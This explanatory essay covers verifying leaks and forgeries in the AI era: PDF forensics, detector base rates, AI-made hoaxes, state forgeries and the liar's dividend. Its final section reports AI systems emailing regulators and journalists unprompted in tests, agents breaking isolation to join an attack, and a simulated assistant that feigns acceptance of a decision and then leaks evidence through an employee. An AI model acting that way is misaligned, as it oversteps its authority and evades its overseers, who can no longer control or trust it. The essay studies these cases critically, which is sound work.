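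Authorship tests work best when nobody is imitating another writer. A forger with a stolen mailbox can give a language model hundreds of the owner's messages to imitate, run an authorship test on each draft, and discard the drafts that fail. Suppose a genuine memo passes the test 90% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a memo is genuine by 9 if forgeries written without a model pass 10% of the time, but by only about 1.06 if the model's selected drafts pass 85% of the time.

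GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, written for investigative journalists, suggests giving the chatbot Claude five or six verified recordings or transcripts of a speaker and asking it to look for anomalies in a suspect one. This may expose a careless fake. But a forger can use the same samples to make a better fake, so a close match is weak evidence of authenticity when the person's speeches or emails are public.

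A mismatch in style is weak evidence too, because assistants, lawyers and now AI draft much of what executives sign. Short texts may also lack an author's usual words. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, so a 200-word note by him would more likely than not contain none. Small edits are hard to detect as well. David Satter's report was altered through small insertions and deletions in a document he had written, so its overall style would still have matched his.

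### What a PDF records about its own making

*Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (Millet, Valade and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs eight kinds of check on a PDF, including checks of its metadata, internal structure, fonts, images and anything laid over the page. These can reveal changes a reader might miss, such as a digit in a slightly different font from its neighbours or a white box covering the original amount.

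A PDF's structure can also preserve its edit history. Some programs save a change by adding it to the end of the file, which is called an incremental update, and leave the earlier version in place, so an examiner can recover it. But a program may also add an update for an innocent reason, such as numbering the pages.

Checkers therefore need to know what is normal for the organisation that issued the document. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for sick-leave certificates that first learns the internal features of each issuer's genuine files. In a small controlled test with two issuers, it flagged every forgery by casual forgers and by those who paid attention to metadata, with no false alarms. An investigator could do something similar with a leak from a large company if some of the company's genuine invoices were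 available from another source.

### How official processing destroys the traces

The US Justice Department's Epstein files show how little of this evidence may survive an official release. In *A case study in PDF forensics*, Wyatt (2025) ran some checks on all 4,085 PDFs that the department published on 19 December 2025 and closely examined a small random sample. Wyatt works for the PDF Association, an industry body.

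In the sample, the incremental updates came from the department. One added a serial number to every page. Another contained hidden metadata that mentioned OmniPage, a text-recognition program, and something called "Processing-CLI". These traces show how officials prepared the files but don't show who wrote the documents.

The dates had the same limitation. Where files had creation dates, all fell on 18 or 19 December 2025, and each matched the file's modification date. These dates recorded when the department processed the pages, so a 2025 creation date on a supposed 2005 memo did not suggest forgery, though it might normally make a forensic examiner suspicious.

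Officials had also turned the pages into pictures, so the original fonts survived only as shapes. They had reduced photographs to 96 dots per inch and 256 colours and stripped out the camera data. Wyatt thinks the department avoided the JPEG format because it can carry details such as a camera's serial number or location. Leaving out these details protects people named in the files but also removes evidence that could help authenticate a photograph.

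Scan noise was misleading too. Some pages had the staple marks, punched holes and uneven tilt of scanned paper. Others were unusually crisp, with every page tilted by exactly the same amount. Wyatt considers it highly likely that someone converted digital documents into images and tilted them with software. A forger might do the same to make a new memo look like an old scan, so readers can't treat an imitation scan in this release as a sign of forgery.

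Two releases of a common PDF utility gave different results even for a basic fact, which version of the PDF format most of the files used. One counted 209 files in version 1.3, and the other counted 3,817 because it ignored changes recorded in the files' updates. Anyone who relied on a single tool could have mistaken this bug for a finding about the files.

The department's untouched originals may still contain the missing traces. An agency that can't publish its originals could let an outside examiner inspect the disputed ones. It could also record the originals' hashes before redaction, to show later that nobody had replaced them.

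### AI as a checker of consistency

AI models have done best when they had something definite to check. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Claude Sonnet reported that the totals were wrong in 97.2% of the fake receipts. The image generator had drawn plausible digits without calculating them, and a person glancing at the page would not notice that the prices did not add up.

The study also estimated how detection would change if forgers corrected the sums, by discarding every detection that rested on arithmetic alone. Claude's F1 score, which accounts for both missed forgeries and false alarms, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918. But the study did not test new receipts with correct sums. Forgers could also easily fix many of the remaining clues, such as addresses in "Anytown, USA".

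Verifying a mass release requires comparisons across files as well as within them. The loan reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study reported a problem in 9 of 23 cases where the mismatch was inside one file, but in only 5 of 78 where they had to compare files. Software can compare every account number in a collection with every other. Ren and colleagues caution that genuine applicants may have several accounts or old addresses, and they did not measure how many false alarms an automatic comparison would raise.

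These tests involved single receipts and packages of about 45 files, so they give little idea of how an AI system would perform on a company's entire archive. The system would still have one advantage over a detector that returns only a score, because a reporter can check the contradictions it flags, such as two emails that put the same meeting in different cities. Finding no contradictions is much weaker evidence of authenticity, since a forger can run the same search first.

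### Why most flagged files may be genuine

Detectors look much less useful when forgeries are rare. Suppose a collection has a million files, of which 1,000 are forged. A detector that catches 95% of forgeries will flag 950 of them. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it will also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 genuine files, so only about 9% of the flagged files are forged. A newspaper that reported all 10,940 flagged files as fake would be wrong about most of them, and would give anyone embarrassed by a genuine file an excuse to dismiss it as forged.

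Many tools also have false alarm rates above 1%. With Claude Sonnet's rates on receipts, the detector would flag 972 forgeries and almost 70,000 genuine files, so only 1.4% of the flagged files would be forgeries. Tan and colleagues' four AI models had no false alarms, but they were tested on only 200 genuine pictures. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.5%, which would mean about 15,000 false alarms here.

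A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector with the same error rates and independent errors checked the 10,940 flagged files, about 900 forgeries and 100 genuine files would still be flagged. The errors of two similar AI models probably won't be that independent. People's errors in Tan and colleagues' study were largely unrelated to the models' errors, but people made so many that they would be a poor second check. At their average error rates, about 620 forgeries and 3,600 genuine files would still be flagged.

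The detector is much more useful on a short list. In the earlier example of 50 sensational files, ten of which were forged, it would catch nine or ten forgeries and probably raise no false alarm. Chen describes a newsroom guide that treats such tools as steps in a longer investigation, not as conclusive tests of authenticity.

### A forger who can run the test first

Researchers who make forgeries for these tests usually don't adjust them in response to the detector. Tan and colleagues used the first working image that each generator produced for each prompt, without choosing the most convincing one. Ren and colleagues knowingly left mismatched account numbers in their forgeries. A determined forger would reject bad images and correct the account numbers.

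A detector that catches 95% of forgeries misses one in 20. A forger with access to it would therefore need about 20 attempts on average to get a version that passes, and could release only that one. The detector would then catch none of the forgeries this forger released, even if published tests had measured the 95% rate correctly. Keeping the detector private makes this harder, but the public then has to trust a test that outsiders can't examine.

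The studies may also underestimate how well careful people can detect forgeries. Tan and colleagues' participants could not zoom in. Those in *GPT4o-Receipt* spent a median of 14 seconds on each image and judged only its appearance. The loan reviewers did not have the genuine originals. An investigator with several weeks can examine the original file and ask the bank for its own copy of a statement.

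## AI-made leaks and false denials observed so far

Researchers made the forgeries in those tests, and few of those researchers tried hard to evade detectors. By 2026, people outside the laboratory were sending AI-made evidence to reporters and posting it alongside genuine releases. Others were dismissing genuine evidence as fake, and experiments suggest this can work.

### The food-delivery whistleblower

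In early January 2026, a post by an anonymous writer posing as a software engineer about to leave an unnamed food delivery company became one of the most popular on Reddit. The writer claimed that the company slowed down ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look faster, and charged customers a fee that it spent on lobbying against drivers' unions. The writer also claimed that drivers who accepted badly paid orders without hesitation got a high "desperation score", and that the software then stopped showing them well-paid ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views.

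In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the journalist Casey Newton describes how he tried to verify the story. He contacted the writer through Reddit and got a reply on the messaging app Signal nine minutes later. The writer would not give a name but sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name hidden. The next morning the writer sent an 18-page technical paper that appeared to come from a behavioural economics division at Uber. It was dated October 2024 and marked "Confidential" on every page. Its charts, diagrams and formulas described the system behind the desperation score.

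The paper fooled Newton at first because it looked like many AI research papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. But it supported all the other accusations in the post, including some unrelated to the score, such as evading regulators. Toward the end, it described a plan to listen through drivers' phones for crying or arguments and adjust their pay accordingly.

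Such a perfect fit is a reason for suspicion, because a real paper written in 2024 for some other purpose would probably have confirmed only one or two of the accusations. A paper generated to support the post could easily cover them all.

The writer pressured Newton by mentioning that other reporters also had the paper. Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help him understand it, and the writer answered "Not really". Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which found the hidden watermark that Google's image generator adds. When he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the writer said goodbye and later deleted the Signal account. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company read the paper for Newton and pointed out several mistakes. The engineer explained that companies describe their experiments in narrowly focused documents and don't put sinister plans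 in writing. Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied that the post was about them.

A more careful hoaxer could have passed all these checks. Some image generators add no watermark, and a language model could have written a dull report on one experiment instead of a confession to everything. An accomplice or a chatbot could have posed as the helpful colleague. An Uber employee whom Newton had found without the writer's help would have been harder to deceive.

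Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found the paper highly credible, largely because hardly anyone would have taken the time to write 18 pages of technical detail just to trick a reporter. Software can now produce the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds. He adds that no good reporter would have published a story based on one document from an unknown source, though plenty would have spent time investigating it. The public was easier to convince, and millions of people read the accusations without seeing either the badge or the paper.

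### Fakes around the Epstein files

AI-made pictures and videos spread on social media after the Department of Justice published its large batch of Epstein files on 30 January 2026. DW's *Fact check* (2026) of 12 February examined some of the most widely shared. Three images seemed to show Epstein alive in Israel, and one post sharing them got more than five million views. DW found a larger version of one image, with meaningless writing on the street signs and a visible Gemini watermark.

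A video of Donald Trump and Epstein at a party with children was harder to dismiss because part of it was real. Someone had used AI to animate a 1997 photograph and add the children. DW found the original photograph through a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. As with David Satter's altered report, comparing the two versions showed what someone had added.

Some people apparently trying to uncover evidence created false evidence instead. They asked Grok, the chatbot on X, to "unblur" the faces of alleged victims in the released pictures, and one such request got more than 17.6 million views. Grok can't recover a hidden face this way, so it generates a fictional one. If a real woman resembles that face, strangers could wrongly identify her as a victim.

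DW's *Fact check* (26 February 2026) describes an AI-made picture of Mark Zuckerberg sitting beside Epstein. The released files contain a real photograph of Zuckerberg, reportedly from a dinner in 2015, but Epstein isn't in it. Another viral post, which could have been written without AI, claimed that Greece had refused entry to the actor Tom Hanks because of the files, and named a Greek foreign minister who does not exist.

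These fakes circulated alongside the archive without anyone having to plant them in it. Most were pictures and videos, which spread more easily on social media than a forged invoice would. DW notes that there was too much material to check every claim, so less popular fakes may have gone unnoticed.

### What an official index can settle

On 2 September 2026 an X user posted a picture of Epstein with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, marked with a case number and a document number as if it came from the official files. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) searched the department's website and found no record with either number. OpenAI's checking tool detected a watermark in the picture. The picture seems to have come from a Facebook post labelled as AI content. Whoever first shared it may not have meant to deceive anyone, but the post on X did not include the label.

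Searching for the number works however realistic the picture is, and anyone can do it without studying shadows or paying for a detector. People who receive an ordinary leak can rarely run this check, because there is no official list of what the leak should contain.

A forger can get around a simple search by copying a real document number onto a false page. The reader then has to open the official page with that number and compare the two. Searching by name is less reliable because the software may miss names in photographs or bad scans. *The New York Times* used AI to build a tool that put the results of the department's search into a spreadsheet. Reporters then followed the links and checked each mention in context.

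A number missing from the index shows only that the page is not in the published files. DW reports that the department identified more than six million potentially relevant pages and released about half, so a forger can claim that a fake page comes from the unreleased half. The department has also removed pages and put them back, so dated copies of the index are useful. A page's presence in the index also doesn't prove that its stated author wrote it, since the official files include the letter to Larry Nassar.

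### False documents in state campaigns

Some governments have begun to use AI much as the Reddit hoaxer did. The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026) describes a campaign against Raphaël Glucksmann, a French member of the European Parliament whom many expect to run for president in 2027. A website imitating the news outlet Blast published a story about an invented plot to help his candidacy. According to Glucksmann, the story included false documents, voices copied with AI and a fake video. He did not say whether AI had produced the documents.

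A French security source traced the story to Storm-1516, a propaganda network. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes the network as publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence. In November 2026, hackers published data from the devices of John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia who is considered the network's architect. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirm funding by a Russian think tank. An associate had regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running his fake websites.

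Hacked evidence about a network of forgers needs the same checks as any other leak, because the network's enemies would have a motive to add a false payment record.

A forgery from December 2026 caused a diplomatic dispute, but nobody has shown that AI played any part in it. On 1 December an anonymous account on the blogging site Medium posted a fake transcript of a telephone call between President Macron and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In the forged text, two pages of Japanese with an English translation, the leaders agreed to keep Ukraine fighting until 2029 and to deprive Russia of Kaliningrad and Crimea.

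The forged transcript contains grammatical errors in both languages, as Lisova (2026) notes in *Russian state media and officials amplify dubious Macron-Burnham call transcript*. The Kremlin's spokesman nevertheless had "no doubts about its veracity", according to The Insider's *Japanese translation errors point to Russian origins of fake Burnham-Macron transcript* (2026). The Russian government was already promoting the transcript when its defence ministry claimed on 3 December that European leaders planned to isolate Kaliningrad, so the claim was not independent evidence, though it may have looked like confirmation. On 4 December Russia summoned the British and French ambassadors.

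*A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) denied that the call had taken place. *Britain, France deny purported phone call over Ukraine conflict* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Downing Street also told Xinhua it publishes summaries of all the prime minister's calls with world leaders. The absence of a summary is weak evidence that the call was fake, because leaders secretly planning to prolong a war would be unlikely to publish one.

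The way the transcript spread is better evidence. Meduza (2026) cites the Russian outlet Agentstvo, which noticed that a South African news site had covered the transcript before it appeared on Medium. That is hard to explain if the Medium post was the original leak. Meduza traced the transcript to Kremlin-linked consultants, and a source told it the aim was to sideline Europe in peace talks.

A leak can also seem independently confirmed when it isn't, because several news sites have published it. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* (2026) describes a Futurism investigation of a company that had bought dozens of legitimate publications and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names. The company later admitted that the names it removed did not belong to real people. A reporter who found the same leak on five such sites would have only one source.

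### Exhausting the people who check

A forgery can do harm even if everyone eventually rejects it. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, first published in 2024, describes a pro-Russian campaign whose operators messaged more than 800 organisations, asking them to verify dubious claims. The operators had made the supporting videos, screenshots and pictures themselves. They wanted to waste fact-checkers' time, or get them to spread the claims by publishing rebuttals.

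CheckFirst's third report on the campaign, *Operation Overload*, counts more than 700 emails and nearly 600 pieces of false content since September 2024, much of it AI-generated or deceptively edited. In 339 emails to one organisation, more than half of the visual material was altered or AI-generated. Neither count separates AI from ordinary editing, so we can't tell from them how much AI added to the campaign's output.

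Suppose a newsroom has time to investigate ten tips a week. It receives exactly ten, five of them genuine, and finds all five stories. If 90 equally convincing forgeries also arrive and the newsroom picks ten of the 100 tips at random, it will pick an average of only 0.5 genuine ones. It then loses nine-tenths of its real stories even if it never publishes a false one. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, made a similar point about the food-delivery hoax when he spoke to Newton, though he assumed the hoax was just a prank.

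So far, experienced fact-checkers seem to have coped with Operation Overload's emails. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that fact-checkers in Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia learned to recognise the emails and warned one another about them. The messages were always in English, used similar sensational words and contained many links, so staff could discard them without investigating each claim.

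This defence worked because the emails were repetitive. With a language model, a sender could write each one in the local language and in a different style, posing as a new reader every time. Fact-checkers could ignore emails from strangers, but then they would miss genuine whistleblowers, who are often strangers.

### What the exposed cases leave out

Watermarks helped expose the Uber badge, one of the pictures of Epstein in Israel, and the von der Leyen image. Forgeries with watermarks are easier to catch, so these cases don't show that most AI forgeries have watermarks.

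Suppose that 60 of 100 forgeries have a watermark, and checkers expose 90% of those but only 10% of the other 40. They will expose 58 forgeries, and 54 of those, or 93%, will have a watermark. However, 36 of the 42 undetected forgeries will have no watermark. Anyone who studied only the exposed forgeries would overestimate how well watermarks work.

None of these cases involved a large, coherent archive forged with AI. The supposed Europcar customer data came closer, but a simple script could have produced it. The known cases don't show whether few people have tried to forge such an archive or whether successful forgeries have gone undetected.

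The Macron–Burnham transcript suggests one reason few people may have tried. Two badly written pages were enough because powerful people wanted to use them. A forger who needs to convince a sceptical newsroom or a court has much more reason to use AI.

### How much a false denial helps

Public figures were calling genuine evidence fake well before generative AI. In 2017 an American mayor, Jim Fouts, dismissed recordings of his offensive remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. The same year Spain's foreign minister responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photographs from 2012. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that such denials can bring.

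Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Most read about the remark, but in two experiments some watched a video of it instead.

In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement calling the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. The researchers asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows how much the denials raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

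| Experiment | Emphasis of the denial | Gain after a written report | Gain after a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Uncertainty | 0.19 | No clear gain |
| February 2021 | Opponents | 0.15 | No clear gain |
| November 2022 | Uncertainty | 0.24 | No clear gain |
| November 2022 | Opponents | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Denying written reports of a scandal brought politicians moderate but consistent gains in support. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. The November 2022 experiment repeated the first one exactly and found one gain for video that the first had not. The researchers suggest this may be because people had become more familiar with deepfakes or because the recent elections had made them more partisan.

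These results are worrying for anyone who publishes leaked documents, which are mostly text. But participants read a news report of spoken remarks, not a leaked memo with an explanation of how reporters had checked it. The denials also called the written story false without claiming that AI had forged a document, and a denial that made that claim could work better or worse.

Another experiment compared a claim of misinformation, a plain denial and an apology as responses to written reports. The claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology did. It also did slightly better than the plain denial, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of the dividend may therefore come from simply denying the report, which politicians could do long before deepfakes. There was also some evidence that a fact-check rejecting the false claim could remove the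 gain.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that people rated politicians much higher as leaders after a false claim that a real video was a deepfake than after an apology. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, mostly students in Germany, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

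This is consistent with the weak results for video in the American experiments, which compared denials with silence. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so it probably lowers the score by itself. The study cannot show whether the deepfake claim did better than saying nothing.

Participants who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the clip was manipulated, but in an exploratory analysis, that belief explained only about a sixth of the claim's advantage over the apology. In the American experiment with the clearest question, 44% of people who saw no response believed the politician had really made the remark, compared with about 36% after a denial. The earlier American experiments found no clear change in belief. People may forgive a politician who denies a scandal even if they don't quite believe the denial.

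### When better verification makes denial easier

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the probability that an unsigned recording is fake even though it has passed a detector. That probability gives a politician's denial a reasonable basis, whether or not the politician is lying.

Suppose there are 9,000 genuine recordings and 1,000 fakes. A detector passes 8,550 of the genuine ones (95%) and 200 of the fakes (20%), so a recording that passes has a 2.3% chance of being fake. If the makers of 90% of the genuine recordings add a digital signature that forgers can't copy, 900 genuine recordings remain unsigned. The detector passes 855 of them and the same 200 fakes, so an unsigned recording that passes has a 19% chance of being fake.

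Signatures therefore protect signed recordings but make unsigned ones easier to deny, which is bad for leaks because most leaked files are unsigned. The calculation shows how much doubt is reasonable, but the experiments suggest that many people support a politician for reasons other than doubt about the evidence.

### Warnings and trust in genuine material

People can also reject genuine evidence when no one has lied to them about it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, uses the term "perceived AI deepfake" for true material that people believe is fake. It argues that people's biases lead them to reject true information they dislike. The doubts about Mitch McConnell's real photograph may be another example.

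Warnings about fakes could make this worse. Grohmann and colleagues cite studies by Luo and colleagues and by Van der Meer and colleagues as evidence that awareness of misinformation can make people distrust accurate information. Their own experiment found no direct effect of a false deepfake claim on trust in the media. People who thought the real clip was manipulated trusted the media somewhat less, but they may have been distrustful already. In the American experiments, denials also did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. These studies tested a single exposure, so they provide little evidence about the effect of hearing such claims every week for years.

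Labels on particular fakes seem to be more helpful than general warnings, because they identify which video to disbelieve without giving viewers a reason to doubt all of them. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) found the effect in its title using fake and genuine videos of Joe Biden.

The difference matters most when forgeries are rare. Suppose a release of 10,000 files contains 100 forgeries, and a general warning makes readers reject one in ten of the files they would otherwise have believed, without helping them tell which are forged. They would reject up to 10 forgeries and 990 genuine files. A newsroom that finds a forgery in a leak should therefore identify the file, explain how it was exposed, and say which other important files it has checked.

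## Evidence released by AI systems or attributed to them

People decided what to send out in the releases discussed so far, but in tests, several AI systems have made that decision themselves. Conversely, when someone presents a post, a hidden document, a log or another record as an AI system's work, a person may have written or altered it.

### Experiments on AI whistleblowing

AI whistleblowing, in which a system reports suspected wrongdoing unprompted, became widely known in May 2025 through the system card, or safety report, for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. In one test the model worked as an information management assistant at an invented drug company. Its instructions were to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. A simulated employee asked a simple question only loosely related to any fraud. The model went through the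 files and concluded that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before the user could step in, it emailed the FDA and the health department's inspector general, and copied the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica.

Anthropic saw similar but milder actions under subtler instructions. It also ran a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on 414 automated test conversations with each of several models. The classifier flagged surprising high-impact actions in 58 conversations with Claude Opus 4, 45 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 with Claude Sonnet 4. These counts include actions other than whistleblowing, and they depend on the scenarios, since a model can report wrongdoing only if the conversation contains some.

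The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which gives many companies' models a similar test. According to *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025), the model keeps logs at an invented firm, Veridian Healthcare, and reads four incriminating documents one after another. It has a log writer and an email tool, and is told that nobody will monitor its outputs. Another AI model then looks for attempts to contact a government agency or a news organisation, ignoring emails within the company.

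When instructed to act boldly, models tried to contact the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2 Flash tried to contact the government in every run, while OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter. Claude Opus 4 also wrote to the media in 80% of runs. Willison regards the exercise as play-acting, because the instructions, the documents and the email tool all lead the model toward the same ending.

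*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, used more varied scenarios to test what affects how often agents report wrongdoing. The rate differed widely between model families. Telling an agent to act morally raised it substantially. Agents reported less often when their assigned task was more complex, and when they had more tools and a detailed workflow. An ordinary AI office assistant has a complicated job, many tools and no instruction to act morally, so the SnitchBench rates are probably much higher than those in real workplaces. Models also showed fewer signs of recognising the scenarios as tests than in comparable earlier work.

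In a real incident in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a search of about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. The search found none, although between three and six briefly considered it and many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Besides being real, the case differs from the staged frauds because the agents were working on a hacking exercise and the wrongdoers were their fellow agents.

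### Why a report can be wrong

All the frauds in these experiments were invented. In SnitchBench, models from three companies wrote to the government in every run. Their messages all came from the same four staged files, but a regulator who received them might count them as independent warnings. If models report staged files as often as genuine ones, a model's report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the recipient can use it to choose which files to examine but not to judge whether they are authentic.

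An attacker could place a few forged memos about a fictional fraud in a folder that a rival firm's AI assistant will read. The assistant might then email an accusation of fraud from a real company account. The email could carry a valid DKIM signature, and the firm's server records would confirm that it came from inside, so the message would pass every check.

Genuine files can mislead an AI system too, if it lacks context. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay that favours such reporting, gives the example of an assistant that notices someone has removed three safety tests with the comment "remove flaky tests". This could be sabotage, but the assistant finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, so it files no report. An assistant without access to the approval records could not have ruled out sabotage.

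Models also sometimes report plainly harmless acts. In later tests that Anthropic ran with Petri, an auditing tool, some models tried to report a company for discharging clean water into the ocean, according to The Decoder. The researchers suggest that the models were responding to cues in the story instead of weighing the harm.

The details in an AI system's report need checking even if the source files are sound. When Willison gave the four SnitchBench files to several models, Claude Opus 4 reported at least 12 hidden deaths to the FDA, while o4-mini reported 7 to the company's own compliance staff. The files may have contained both totals, so neither model necessarily made up its figure. DeepSeek-R1 more clearly changed the details when it told journalists that an estimated 100,000 patients could die. The other two models wrote that 50,000 to 100,000 could be harmed. DeepSeek-R1 seems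 to have taken the top of that range and reported all of the harm as deaths.

Even the identity of the sender can be unclear. Claude Opus 4 signed its email to the FDA as "AI Assistant" and, on the next line, "Clinical Data Analyst", which a hurried reader could take for an employee's job title. It also offered to testify, but another copy of the model could answer questions about the files only if someone gave them to it, and its answers would come from a new reading of the same documents, not from a witness's memory.

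An AI system may also leak evidence through a person, which hides its own part in the leak. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found conflicting safety results for a model the company was about to launch, and emailed the chief executive, who had "decided to proceed". Atlas replied that it respected the decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee called Jenny and helped her leak it.

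A reporter who received Jenny's documents could confirm that she worked there and got them at work. But Atlas had chosen what she saw, so the selection could mislead even if Jenny was honest. Reporters already ask sources how they obtained their files. They now have reason to ask whether an AI system found the files, and to request the whole folder, not only the pages it picked. The simulation doesn't show how often this would happen. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome.

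### An approved channel for AI reports

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should give the systems they use internally an approved whistleblowing channel and train them to use it well. As AI takes over research work, employees may no longer see enough detail to notice misconduct, and those who do can lose their careers by reporting it. An AI system that notices misconduct could tell its user, but the user may be responsible for it. In one example, an agent asked to speed up a training process discovers that an outside account can reach unreleased models, and that its user granted the access and switched off the alerts.

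Under the essay's draft rules, the system should weigh how likely and serious the misconduct is, whether a human would have information it lacks, and whether it can investigate without alerting anyone. The essay does not settle whether the system should contact outsiders when the internal channel is compromised.

An approved channel could also make reports easier to verify by requiring the system to attach the original files with their hashes, list the folders it had searched and those it could not open, and distinguish quotations from its own inferences. An unsolicited email to a regulator would include these details only if the model happened to add them.

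The main concern in the essay is false reports. If few tasks involve misconduct, mistaken reports can easily outnumber justified ones, just as a detector's false alarms can outnumber the rare forgeries it finds. An internal team could sort through the reports, but sending them all to the police or the press would accuse many innocent people. This is a good reason to start with an internal channel, though it is least useful when the company's leaders are the wrongdoers.

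The agents would also need to store evidence where the suspected user can't see it, and perhaps to hide some of their reasoning too. An AI system with bad aims could use the same hiding places, so the essay recommends that company monitors be able to read them. People could feed the agents fabricated evidence to damage a colleague. Companies have little incentive to install software that might report them, and they could quietly sabotage the reporting channel.

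Privacy is another objection. The essay argues that the additional loss of privacy is small, because AI companies already plan to monitor their staff far more extensively. This is less convincing for a company without such plans.

Anthropic has been more cautious. The essay quotes the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which calls the model's whistleblowing "unintended behavior". The card advises customers not to give a model powerful tools in a setting where it may see apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

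### People posing as agents on Moltbook

A record that supposedly comes from an AI system may come from a person. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where AI agents would post and humans would only watch. People soon shared screenshots that appeared to show agents planning channels that humans could not read. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into three of the most popular screenshots. He traced two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

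The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to check whether a poster was an AI system, so a person could post directly with a simple command. A poorly protected database also let outsiders change existing posts. Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents.

A text detector would have done little to show whether an agent or a person sent a post, because a person can ask a chatbot to write one in an agent's voice. Even if an agent did send the post, its owner may have told it what to write. To find out, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and a log of what it did before posting, which were often on the owner's computer.

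In July, OpenAI's agents set up an unsanctioned message board, and their messages sounded much like the Moltbook screenshots. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" A reader could not have told the real board from the fake posts by their style. METR had better evidence than style because it could trace nearly every message it sampled to the agent that wrote it.

### When rerunning a model is a test

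Sometimes the evidence comes from the model itself. At the end of November 2025 Richard Weiss published a long text about the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude Opus 4.5 to have. He had extracted it from the model, not from a leaked file. When he asked the model for its instructions, he noticed a mention of a section called "soul overview" and got the model to write out the rest. Since models often make up such documents on request, he repeated the extraction many times, ran several copies of the model in parallel and kept the passages that matched.

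If a model produces nearly the same document in several independent attempts, that is good evidence that it memorised the text in training, because an invented document usually differs each time. The attempts are not independent when temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, is zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer to the same request even if it is making the answer up, so ten matching copies count as little more than one. A better test is to use different requests that start at different points in the text, and to try the same requests on an unrelated model as a control.

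In early December Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the text was based on a real document that the company had used in training. She said the extractions were mostly faithful but not always accurate. Weiss's method could show that the model had stored a stable text, but Anthropic had to establish who had written it and why. In January 2026 the company published a later version as Claude's constitution. Differences between the extracted text and the published version aren't necessarily extraction errors, because Anthropic had kept revising the document.

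Rerunning a model works well for checking claims about what it tends to do, but it is a poor way to find out what the model did on a particular occasion. Anyone who doubts that Claude Opus 4 will email the FDA can repeat the test, as Willison did.

Failing to reproduce a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that a screenshot of it was forged. If a chatbot gives a particular piece of dangerous advice once in every 10,000 times it is asked a question, a reporter who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing it. But if a million people ask the same question, about 100 of them will get the dangerous answer, and they are the ones most likely to post a screenshot.

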